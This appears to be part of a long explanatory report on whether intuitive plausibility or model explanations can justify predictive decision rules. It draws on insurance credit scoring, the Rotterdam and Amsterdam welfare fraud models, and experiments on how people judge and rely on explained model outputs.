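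Requiring an explanation would remove chance findings that look silly but not those that look sensible, while testing on new customers would catch both. Credit scores have passed such tests with different insurers and in different years, so requiring an explanation would add little evidence that they predict claims.

The white paper also allows plausibility to count in a factor's favour. It tells reviewers to question p-values above 5%, but says reasonable business judgement can sometimes support a factor with a higher one. This makes sense when data are scarce and outside evidence is good. For example, bad brakes surely cause crashes, even if a small insurer has too few claims to prove it. But reviewers who follow the guidance may accept a familiar factor with weak statistical evidence and delay an unfamiliar one with strong evidence.

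An explanation is more useful for deciding whether a pattern will last. During the pandemic, many American borrowers could pause their loan payments without damage to their credit records. If low scores predict claims because careless people tend to have them, the pause may have kept some careless drivers' scores up without making them drive any better. Washington's commissioner argued in 2021 that the pause had made scores unreliable. An insurer could check this against later claims, but someone who knew why scores predict claims could have foreseen the problem without waiting for them.

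Knowing why credit scores predict claims would also help in judging fairness. Hardship exceptions correct prices if low scores predict claims because they reflect carelessness, but subsidise some drivers if the reason is lack of money. The correlation alone can't show which explanation is right. For this purpose, a plausible explanation that nobody has checked may be worse than none, because a legislator who believes that low scores reflect irresponsibility has no reason to ask for evidence, while one who knows that the cause is unknown may do so.

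### New York's letter and the 2025 manual

New York's insurance regulator, the Department of Financial Services, set a stricter standard in July 2024. Its Circular Letter No. 7 covers insurers that use artificial intelligence or outside consumer data to price policies or decide whom to cover. The department expects them to show a statistical relationship between each factor and risk, and to be able to explain the logical relationship between the two. An insurer in New York should therefore have an explanation ready, whereas under the NAIC's white paper a reviewer may ask for a rational explanation if concerns remain.

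The department also wants insurers to check whether their models disproportionately affect protected groups and, if so, to look for a legitimate reason and a less discriminatory alternative. An insurer can answer these questions partly with data, as the FTC did when it added race to its model. An insurer can more easily supply a logical relationship. Both the insurers' explanation about responsibility and the rival explanation about small repairs would qualify as one, although they have different implications for a driver who has lost a job.

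The NAIC has moved from writing guidance to helping states with reviews. Its staff examine insurers' models at a state's request and keep the reports in a database that only regulators can see. According to a June 2025 draft of the NAIC's *Model Review Manual* (2025), the white paper initially guided these reviews. The draft includes the white paper and later appendices on other types of model. Under the draft, staff would concentrate on the 20 largest insurance groups and on outside companies that operate in at least ten states.

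According to the manual, staff do not recommend accepting or rejecting a model or any factor in it. They also do not analyse whether a factor is correlated with characteristics that insurers may not use or has a disparate impact. Each state has to decide whether a factor is acceptable, so two commissioners could read the same report and disagree about the same credit score.

The law firm Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* (2025) reports that an NAIC working group published a proposed framework in December 2025 for regulating the outside companies that sell data and models to insurers. Many credit-based insurance scores come from such companies. If the framework gives regulators better access to these scores, reviewers could examine the facts used to calculate them instead of judging whether "credit" sounds sensible for a car insurer to consider.

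## Welfare fraud scores in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports (2023) and the magazine WIRED later obtained the model and tested it themselves. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe the tests in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*.

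Rotterdam built the model with the consulting firm Accenture. The model scored each recipient's risk of breaking the rules from 0 to 1, and officials usually investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 people with the highest scores. Some had to send in bank statements or proof of address. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to cuts in benefits, large repayments, or the loss of benefits altogether.

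The model learned from 12,707 past investigations, according to a WIRED story reprinted by PS News (2023). About half of the people in this data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of the recipients the city checked at random. The data mixed these random checks with anonymous tips and themed investigations, which might cover all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

The model used 315 features of each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, languages, past relationships, money problems, and caseworkers' comments on the person's attitude and appearance. An earlier Lighthouse investigation, *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, also lists hobbies and mental health history. The model combined these features in 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions. Each tree corrected errors left by the trees before it. Anyone could read the list of features, but the decision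 rule was impossible to understand.

The city evaluated the model and found it only 50% better than random selection at finding fraud. If random checks catch 21 of every 100 people investigated, the model would catch about 32, and two-thirds of its investigations would find nothing. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at a graph of the model's accuracy for the reporters, called it "essentially random guessing".

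### Changing one feature at a time

Rotterdam gave the reporters the model but refused to release the training data. It then sent them a set of graphs and accidentally left the data in the graphs' code. The data did not include names or the outcomes of the investigations.

The reporters first compared the scores of different groups, such as men and women, in the original data. They then made two copies of the data, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and scored both. Only the gender feature differed between the copies, so it must have caused any difference in the scores.

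| | People as they are in the data | Changing only this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Women's average score compared with men's | 0.01 higher | Almost 0.02 higher |
| Parents' share of the high-risk group, relative to their share of everyone | Almost 1.7 times | 1.09 times (one child) |
| Chance of a high-risk score without having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost 2 times | More than 1.5 times |

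Parenthood itself had little effect on the score. Parents scored high mostly because of other features that tend to accompany parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. The effect of gender was larger than it first appeared, because women's other features partly offset it. The list of features shows that the model used gender and parenthood, but not whether they raised or lowered the score, or by how much.

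The tests also revealed effects that few people would have guessed. One feature recorded a person's language as one of 265 codes. Many people had the code 0, which the city admitted it didn't understand, and the model rated an unusually large share of them as high risk. Caseworkers wrote fewer comments about the attitude of people with poor Dutch, and when the reporters built the profile of a young migrant worker, leaving out such comments raised the score slightly. A reader of the list of features would probably have worried instead that a caseworker's bad opinion could count against someone.

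The small effects of individual features added up. About 20 features dealt with language, and when the reporters set all the features for Dutch proficiency to poor instead of good, people were 2.22 times as likely to get a high-risk score. The profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to get a high-risk score as that of a single Dutch man.

These tests show how the model behaved, but not whether its decision rule was valid, because the reporters didn't have the outcomes they needed to check whether groups with high scores broke welfare rules more often. Some of the altered profiles were unrealistic, such as a person over 60 with a young child, although tests on artificial data gave mostly similar results.

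### Which features a committee would allow

Rotterdam's audit office had already criticised the model in its 2021 report *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"). According to Dutch parliamentary questions published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the model could pick up ethnic background indirectly through features such as low literacy. The auditors also found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them. Rotterdam stopped using the model that year.

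The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit then asked a committee of five, including two people from ombudsmen's offices and two academics, which of the features a city could defend. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) judged 17 of them. They asked whether each feature had a substantive link to the purpose of the checks, which is close to a test of intuitive plausibility. They also considered whether it was a proxy for a protected trait, depended on opinion, or went out of date quickly.

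The committee accepted six features: age, missed appointments, reminders to send in information, taking part in a programme to find work, type of household, and a rule that adjusts benefits for people who share housing costs. It rejected eleven, including gender, postcode, number of children, ADHD, visits to a psychologist, assertiveness and professional appearance. It accepted missed appointments because it thought they reasonably suggest that someone isn't cooperating, and rejected assertiveness because nobody can measure it objectively. It rejected experience in a particular industry partly because the job market changes from year to year.

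Low literacy was harder to judge. The committee thought it could clearly indicate a risk of mistakes in an application, and would have given a city more room to use it to find people who needed help with their forms. But the committee would not let a city use it to select people for a strict and stressful check, because low literacy is also a proxy for origin. The feature is equally plausible and predictive in both cases, so the committee's judgment depends on what the city does to the people it selects.

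The committee approved age as a feature, but Rotterdam's model had some of its weakest evidence on age. Age was by far the model's most important feature, and younger people got higher scores. The training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative dataset of the same size would have included about 880. The committee deliberately left data quality to existing guidance, so its approval meant that it had no objection in principle to using age, not that it supported the rule this model had learned. A model built entirely from approved features could still give young people high scores based on a few dozen cases.

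The committee also rejected the type of model, because the city could only have told recipients how many of the model's trees had selected them because of their age and how many because of their household. El Aazani and colleagues wanted an explanation that people could contest, such as that the city had selected them for being between two given ages and living in a certain type of household.

### Amsterdam's fifteen features

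Amsterdam began designing a more defensible system, called Smart Check, in 2019. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), published by the Pulitzer Center, describes its history. Caseworkers screened each new welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who found no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases. Smart Check was supposed to take over the screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find more of the applications with errors. Officials expected it to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

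The model used 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, from the same family as the pneumonia model, so staff could see how each feature affected a score. The model sent an application for investigation if its score was above 0.56.

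The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member body of welfare recipients and advocates, objected after it heard about the plan in autumn 2021, which led the city to use fewer features and to drop age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The council also argued that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

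The 3% figure somewhat understates what the model could have found, since the model was meant to flag significant errors as well as fraud. But the council mainly objected to scoring applicants at all, and the city could not resolve that objection by removing another feature. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought there was "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to agree.

### Bias without a biased feature

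Lighthouse Reports analysed Smart Check with the city's cooperation. The developers had trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. They tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. The original model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

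Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those the model flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three rows show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last shows one against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more often mistaken. A model generally can't equalise all four rows if one group really has more applications that need investigating. Amsterdam chose to equalise the second row, so that each group would bear an equal share of needless investigations.

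Nationality was not among the 15 features, so none of the model's curves could show this bias. Suppose non-Dutch applicants have, on average, more addresses on file. A curve that adds points for several addresses might look sensible and still raise their scores. A reviewer has to compare the results for each group to find this bias.

The table also implies that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data had cases labeled as worth investigating. The non-Dutch applicants may have made more errors, or staff may have been more suspicious of them. The city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation.

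The developers corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Among the cases worth investigating, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. They did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and a high score and made the two groups' shares of wrong flags almost equal. But the gap between parents and other applicants grew, which the city had not checked for. In internal tests, the model seemed to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

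The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot.

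Lighthouse Reports can explain the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people, so the model's scores were probably too high for ordinary applicants. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though chance may have contributed, at least to the gap between men and women. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% difference would be about 3.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.6. But if chance could produce a gap that large, 1,600 applications were also too few to show that the model was fair.

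Smart Check's features had therefore passed several reviews, and its most obvious proxies were gone, but serious faults remained. They came from the labels, from differences between the training cases and ordinary applicants, and from the combined effect of acceptable features, which differed between groups. A reviewer can't detect any of these by asking whether "number of addresses" makes sense as a feature.

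### Three complaints about a feature

People who object to a feature in a welfare model may mean that it doesn't predict fraud, that it predicts fraud for the wrong reason, or that it shouldn't count even if it predicts fraud. A complaint about hobbies or appearance could be any of these, and a city needs to know which before it can reply.

A city can use data to test the complaint that a feature doesn't predict rule-breaking. It can check whether people with the feature break the rules more often in a random sample of recipients, and whether the model does worse on new cases when the feature is removed. Rotterdam was in a good position to do this because it had checked some people at random. The complaint could well have been true of much of the model, since the model did little better than chance.

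Whether a feature predicts for the wrong reason is harder to establish. Braun and colleagues give the example of anonymous tips that uncover more fraud than themed investigations. Suppose that tips are right 60% of the time, themed checks find something 20% of the time, and more of the women in the data were there because of a tip:

| People who broke a rule | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated after a tip | 450 of 750 | 150 of 250 |
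| Investigated in a themed check | 50 of 250 | 150 of 750 |
| Total | 500 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |

A model trained on the totals would learn to score women as riskier, although men and women whom the city had investigated in the same way broke the rules equally often. Gender would still predict well on more data of the same kind. A random sample could show whether women break the rules more often, but Rotterdam had mixed its random checks with the rest of the training data.

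A feature can also predict something other than what the score is supposed to measure. People who read poorly may make more mistakes on forms without being any more dishonest. Rotterdam told the reporters that it wanted to find unreported changes in people's finances or living situation, which covers both fraud and forgetfulness. The city could use its records to check which one low literacy predicted only if it had recorded the two separately.

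Evidence that a feature predicts fraud can't settle whether a city should use it at all. Someone can object to treating people as suspects for seeing a psychologist even if such visits predict fraud. In April 2021 the trade union FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), a civil rights group, asked Rotterdam's council to stop profiling welfare recipients with fraud algorithms and help them with their paperwork instead. They also wanted all algorithmic risk profiling of citizens to stop until it was clear whether it could be lawful.

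Facts are still relevant to this complaint, because whether a model's use is proportionate depends partly on how many innocent people it sends to investigators and what happens to them there. Testing can also show whether a city has ignored a trait it agreed to ignore, as Amsterdam's figures on nationality did. But better procedures may not persuade the people concerned. In *Automatically disadvantaged?*, the Max Planck Society describes a study of what benefit recipients think of AI in welfare decisions, with Smart Check as its example. A hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not change their basic opposition.

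### Explaining criteria while making them

Most debate about explaining models concerns what to tell a person after a decision. In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), the law professor Katherine Strandburg argues that public bodies also need explanations earlier, while they are choosing the decision criteria. In a large public system, different people set the goals, turn them into criteria, and apply the criteria to individual cases. If the people who write the criteria can't explain them, the people who set the goals can't tell whether the criteria serve those goals.

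Strandburg's model for this is American administrative law. An agency that proposes a regulation usually has to publish it with its reasons and data, invite comments, and respond to the main criticisms. People who have to explain their decisions often notice gaps in their reasoning themselves, and outsiders can then point out biases or kinds of cases that the agency overlooked.

Strandburg would have an agency publish which parts of a decision it wants to automate, what outcome the model predicts, which features it uses, and how officials should combine its output with other information. A separate record would cover where the training data came from and how the agency tested the model. An agency can disclose most of this even if its model is inscrutable. She thinks secrecy agreements with contractors should not excuse withholding any of it.

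In Rotterdam, such a record could have exposed several faults without anyone having to follow 500 decision trees. An official who had to define the language code 0 would have found that nobody knew what it meant. A description of the training data would have shown how few young people it included. Rotterdam's code included a script for checking whether the model flagged some groups too often. The city told the reporters that it had not used the script, and a duty to publish the results would have given it a good reason to do so.

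Strandburg accepts that people who can't read a rule lose a chance to imagine unusual cases where it would go wrong. Her example is the asthma rule, which the pneumonia researchers could in principle have foreseen but noticed only when they read a model. She would not ban inscrutable models for this reason. Whether their benefits outweigh the risk is a value judgement, and she wants the people who set the goals, including the public where appropriate, to make it.

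Amsterdam had a readable model and explained a great deal about it, but only late in the process. The Participation Council first heard of Smart Check about two years after work on it began. City council members learned of it only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing the council instead of asking it to decide. By then, officials had settled many technical questions, but in her view the city still had not debated what kind of profiling it considered justified.

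Explaining the model earlier would probably not have helped anyone predict the reversed bias, which appeared only when the city tried the model on new applications. But it would have given elected politicians and recipients a chance to object to the whole idea before the city spent an estimated €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### After the two models

In 2023 Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it was redesigning its model to be as transparent as possible, "easy to explain and without any appearance of bias", but would not share details. By then it had concluded that the model's features about Dutch language skills were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. The city also set up a council of academic experts to advise it on algorithms, and the council's first annual report covers August 2022 to December 2023. The audit office has since reviewed the city's algorithms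 again. *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*, on the local government website Gemeente.nu, describes the office's second report as much milder than the first. In May 2024 the city council adopted *Check de gemeentelijke check*, a motion on welfare checks which states that past algorithms had wrongly selected people and increased distrust of the government.

Amsterdam has given up using AI to evaluate welfare applicants, according to Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city. Its entry for Smart Check in the national Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as "Out of use". In the entry, the city still says that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and is better than staff at spotting applications to investigate, although the pilot supported neither claim.

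Caseworkers have gone back to screening the applications. When the city tested their decisions for comparison with the model, it found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times as of June 2025.

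## Experiments on how people judge a model's rule

The doctors, commissioners and welfare recipients in the cases above judged real rules in uncontrolled conditions, so nobody can tell how they would have reacted to the same rule with a different explanation. In an experiment, researchers can change only the explanation.

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) begin with a theory of when an explanation can help someone. For any case x, such as a loan applicant, they distinguish the right answer f(x), the model's answer g(x), and the model's error z(x), which is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. Methods such as LIME derive their explanations from g alone, and these explanations can help people predict the model's answer. But they prove that once people have seen that answer, such an explanation can't help them judge whether it is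 right unless they bring some knowledge of the task. The proof assumes that the model already gives the best answer it can, so its workings provide no further information about f(x).

They illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. The model labels an article "sports" and highlights the word "basketball". The alien learns that the model connects this string of characters with sports, but cannot tell whether it should.

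People who know something about the task can use intuitions about *relevance*, or which features should count, and *mechanism*, or how those features should count. An example of the latter is that more education should mean a lower risk of reoffending. An explanation can also give people new knowledge. For example, a model that detected fake reviews of Chicago hotels treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. The word seems irrelevant until someone explains that people who invent a hotel stay tend to leave out specific details, such as the street.

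### Same prediction, different highlight

To test the role of intuition, Chen, Feng and colleagues recruited 242 Americans online and asked them to guess whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant saw eight profiles that listed only age and education. Each profile came with a prediction and a highlighted feature, which the researchers had made up but presented as a model's output. The profiles described either people in their mid-twenties with a master's degree or people in their late forties who had left school after middle school.

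The first hypothesis was that people without intuitions would agree with the model more often. For 106 participants, the researchers renamed the two features "A" and "B". These participants agreed with 70.6% of the predictions, compared with 54.3% among the 136 who saw the real names.

The second hypothesis was that people would agree more when the explanation fitted their intuitions. The researchers tested this on the 70 participants who had said that education matters more than age and that income rises with both.

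| Prediction for a 25-year-old with a master's degree | Highlighted feature | Agreement with predictions of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Over $50,000 | Education | 90.7% |
| Over $50,000 | Age | 83.6% |
| Under $50,000 | Age | 25.0% |
| Under $50,000 | Education | 22.1% |

Only the first two rows isolate the effect of the explanation, because their predictions are the same. Highlighting age made the explanation odd, since being young is a strange reason to expect a high income. Agreement fell by seven percentage points (p = 0.017), or ten fewer agreements out of 140, with 70 people judging two profiles of each type. The much larger drop in the last two rows may have little to do with explanations. Chen, Feng and colleagues point out that participants would have disagreed with those predictions even if they had ignored the highlighting.

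The table also helps explain the first result. Half the predictions conflicted with the belief that education matters more, so people who held that belief were bound to reject many of them. When the predictions fitted it, they agreed 87% of the time, more often than the people who saw only "A" and "B". Intuition seems to have made people more selective, and they might have agreed more than anyone else with a model that always gave plausible answers.

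### Rules that predict equally well

A learning program trained on records of 8,124 mushrooms produced the rule that a mushroom with a foul odour is poisonous. That rule fits 2,160 poisonous mushrooms in the data and no edible ones. A variant of the program produced the rule that a mushroom is poisonous if it has a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring. This rule fits 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones.

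Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, questioned the usual assumption among researchers that people prefer shorter rules. They ran five online experiments with 390 people in the United States, Britain and Canada, who made 2,958 judgments. In the first three, participants saw pairs of learned rules and rated which seemed more plausible on a five-point scale. They were told that they didn't need to check whether the rules were correct. The rules concerned mushrooms, traffic accidents by country, the quality of living in cities, and film ratings. In most pairs, the two rules were about equally accurate and covered similar numbers of cases.

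The first experiment tested how a rule's length affected people's preferences. The table gives Kendall's τ, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Positive values mean that people preferred longer rules.

| Topic | Pairs of rules | First experiment | With a test on the word "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of living | 36 | 0.20 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 0.05 (not significant) | Not reported |
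| Films | 32 | −0.01 (not significant) | Not reported |

People did not prefer shorter rules on any topic, and on two they preferred longer ones. The second experiment tested whether they preferred longer rules because they misread "and". A rule about cities that are European capitals *and* host many festivals covers only cities that meet both conditions, but someone might read it as covering every city that meets either one. New participants first had to pass test questions on this. Among them, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and shrank for mushrooms. But the questions also excluded more people. For mushrooms, the share failing the entry quiz rose from 13% to 44%, so the remaining participants may also have been more careful in other ways.

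In the third experiment, participants judging film rules also saw how often each rule was right and how many films it covered. One rule covered 995 films and was right about 52% of them, while another covered 55 films and was right about 53%. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the first figure and 13 for the second, so the one-point difference is not evidence that the second rule is more accurate. Participants nevertheless tended to prefer rules with a higher percentage (τ = 0.24), and the number of films covered had no significant effect on their preferences.

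In the fourth experiment, other people rated how relevant each feature or condition seemed, and the researchers compared these ratings with the earlier preferences. For cities, people tended to prefer the rule whose most relevant condition had the higher rating (τ = 0.31). The same was true of the most relevant feature for mushrooms (τ = 0.27), although people slightly tended to prefer rules whose features had lower average relevance (τ = −0.11). There was no such link for traffic accidents. One convincing condition may therefore be enough to make a whole rule seem plausible. But a longer rule has more chances to include such a condition, and people preferred longer rules for both cities and mushrooms, so length could explain some of the link.

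In the last experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people prefer rules that mention things they recognise, and found no significant relationship. They estimated recognition from how central a topic's article is in Wikipedia's network of links, which may be a poor guide to what these participants had heard of.

Developers could exploit these preferences. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe related work in which people trusted a rule more when its conditions were related in meaning, such as being a European capital of culture and having many book publishers. Researchers then changed a learning program to favour such conditions, with little loss of accuracy. When many rules fit the data equally well, a program can select the ones that sound most plausible, so a reviewer who finds them sensible has learned mostly about how the program selects rules.

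### Biases that could explain these preferences

*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) covers twenty known errors and shortcuts in human judgment that could affect how people read learned rules. The best known comes from an experiment by psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% of participants chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. A common explanation is that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist.

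A learned rule with many conditions can similarly resemble people's picture of a poisonous mushroom, but the comparison with Linda is loose. The extra detail about Linda is part of the claim whose probability people are judging, so it can only lower that probability. Extra conditions in a rule narrow the cases it applies to, and the prediction may well be more accurate for those cases. Preferring a longer rule is therefore not a logical error in itself, but it is a mistake to take the extra detail as evidence that the rule predicts better when the data show that it doesn't.

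Misreading "and" is a separate problem. In one study that Kliegr and colleagues cite, about a quarter of participants who shaded a diagram to show what "and" meant in the Linda question shaded everyone in either group, rather than only the people in both.

The film result fits a bias called insensitivity to sample size. Tversky and Kahneman asked whether a large or a small hospital would have more days on which over 60% of the babies born were boys. The small one would, since percentages vary more in small groups, but only 22% of participants chose it. Kliegr and colleagues suggest giving the number of cases behind a rule as a count instead of a percentage. This may not be enough, since the film participants could read that a rule was correct for 518 of 995 films, and the number of films still had no clear effect on their preferences.

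Other biases would matter more to someone reviewing a whole model. People look for evidence that supports what they already believe, so a reviewer may pick out the rules that confirm a theory and overlook those that contradict it. People also come to believe statements they hear repeatedly. Learning programs often produce many overlapping rules, so a doubtful pattern that appears in thirty slightly different rules may start to look well established, even though all thirty rest on the same cases.

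Some of these effects oppose each other. A long rule may seem more plausible because it contains one familiar condition, but people sometimes become less convinced of a conclusion when given an extra piece of weak evidence for it. Kliegr and colleagues drew on general psychology and ran no experiments of their own, so their review is more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting how a reviewer will react to a particular rule.

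### Which questions about a defendant seem fair

In 2017, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked 576 Americans about COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk that a defendant will commit a crime. Participants read that judges in a Florida county used such a program to help decide whom to release on bail. They then rated how fair it was to use each of ten kinds of information. The researchers recruited 196 participants through Amazon's crowd-work site and 380 through a survey firm that roughly matched the national population. These are the results for the 196:

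| Information about the defendant | Called it fair |
|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% |
| Own criminal history | 94% |
| Substance abuse | 68% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% |
| Personality | 46% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% |
| Social life and free time | 23% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% |

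Participants also rated eight properties of each kind of information on a seven-point scale. Relevance to the decision had by far the strongest link with fairness. Each extra point of relevance multiplied the odds that a participant would call the information fair by 2.47. A participant with a 50% chance of calling the information fair would have a 71% chance if they rated its relevance one point higher, and an 86% chance if they rated it two points higher.

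The other links were weaker. The odds rose by 29% for each point of belief that the information reflects a cause of breaking bail, by 27% for each point of reliability, and by 18% for each point of control the person has over it. They fell by 16% for each point of belief that using the information would create a vicious cycle, and by 5% for each point of privacy. Beliefs about whether using the information would harm protected groups, or whether it resulted from belonging to one, had no significant effect once the researchers took the other ratings into account. Neither race nor sex was among the ten kinds of information, so this result doesn't show that participants were indifferent to discrimination.

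A single formula based on the eight ratings correctly predicted about 88% of the fairness judgments. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people reason about fairness in much the same way but disagree about the facts, especially causes. They hope better data on those facts could reduce the disagreement.

This may be too optimistic. The same person rated both relevance and fairness, so someone who disliked a question about school grades may have called it irrelevant for that reason. The researchers found that asking about fairness barely changed the overall pattern of the other ratings, but this doesn't show which opinion a participant formed first. Evidence that information is predictive might also fail to convince people that it is relevant, since some people in Kiviat's national survey on insurance and lending called data irrelevant after reading that they were predictive.

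The sample of studies is also narrow. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) reviewed 39 studies of such opinions, of which 23 took place only in the United States and eleven concerned criminal justice. Opinions about bail in Florida, for example, may be a poor guide to what Dutch welfare recipients would accept.

### When opinions change and the rule does not

Agreement, trust and perceived fairness are reactions to a rule, and they can change when the rule's performance has not. In the income experiment, moving the highlight from education to age lowered agreement by seven points. The predictions stayed the same, so the model would have made the same mistakes whatever the people in the profiles earned. The researchers had invented those people, so there were no true incomes to check the predictions against.

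Trust has the same limitation, whether researchers ask people about it directly, as in the husky experiment, or infer it from how often people follow a model. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), which reviews earlier experiments, notes that explanations can increase people's confidence and make a model seem more useful without improving people's decisions.

Perceived fairness is more relevant to justification, because a public body has good reason to care whether people accept the grounds for its decisions. But the participants in the COMPAS survey judged headings such as "current charges" without seeing how many points a charge added or whether the program treated similar defendants alike. The rule for using a heading could be badly fitted even if nearly everyone approved of the heading, just as the Dutch committee's approval of age did not make Rotterdam's rule about young people sound.

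Accuracy compares decisions with what happened, so it can expose a mistake that everyone finds plausible. But most experiments measure the accuracy of a person working with a model. A person can do well by ignoring a bad model, or do badly with a good one, so these results mainly show whether an explanation helps people use the model.

### How people decide whether to overrule a model

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) measured accuracy and also asked participants to think aloud. Half of the 26 participants guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000, this time from nine real facts about the person. The other half guessed people's professions from online biographies. Most participants were experienced with machine learning.

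Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases again in a new order with a model's help. For eight cases, LIME showed which facts or words had most influenced the model's answer. For the other eight, participants saw the two most similar cases from the training data, with the model's answers and the correct ones. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right on ten of the 16.

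| Average accuracy | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| With highlighted features | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

Highlighting features made no significant difference overall. It helped people when the model was right but made them less accurate when it was wrong. With similar cases, people did better than they or the model did alone, although the improvement over working alone was only marginally significant for income (p = 0.07).

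In the recordings, people used three kinds of intuition to decide whether to overrule the model, which may explain this result. The first was a firm view of the answer. One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn good money, and ignored the model's prediction. The second was an objection to the weight the model gave to a feature, such as age. The third concerned the limits of AI, including its biases and its trouble with unusual cases.

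Highlighting seems to have interfered with the first kind. One participant said that the coloured words made them "think less". When the model was wrong and participants had been right on their own, they kept their answer in 13 of 31 cases if they were shown highlighted features and in 24 of 38 if they were shown similar examples. In four of the ten cases in which someone gave up a correct guess about a profession after seeing highlights, they followed the model even though they disagreed with its explanation.

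Similar cases helped partly because they revealed the model's mistakes. If the model had been wrong about both of the most similar people, participants had good reason to doubt it, whether or not its rule made sense. This result is compatible with the proof by Chen, Feng and colleagues because the proof covers only explanations derived from the model, and the true answers came from outside it.

The experiment is small, and Chen, Liao and colleagues advise readers to look at the trends more than the significance tests. All participants worked with the model in the second round, so practice may have helped them. None of them saw the model's answers without an explanation. Chen, Liao and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples helped people less than highlighted features did. Wang and Yin used a different kind of example, which may explain the different result.

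In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) had people guess occupations from short biographies with a model's help. The words highlighted in the biographies affected how fair participants thought the model was, and these fairness judgments were related to how often they followed it. But participants got no better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

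People overruled more of the answers that matched gender stereotypes when the highlighted words were linked to gender and irrelevant to the job. When the highlighted words looked relevant, people tended to let stereotyped mistakes stand. Words that look relevant can still be proxies for gender, which a reviewer who looks only for suspicious words would miss. Amsterdam's model similarly disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants without using nationality.

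### Newer results

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier studies, separating how much explanations could improve people's decisions in theory from how much they actually did. This distinction is useful because people may not know enough to use the information in an explanation, in which case displaying it more clearly might not help them. In one of the studies, people tried to spot deceptive texts with the help of similar cases, LIME highlights or highlights on random words. People were not very good at this task without explanations.

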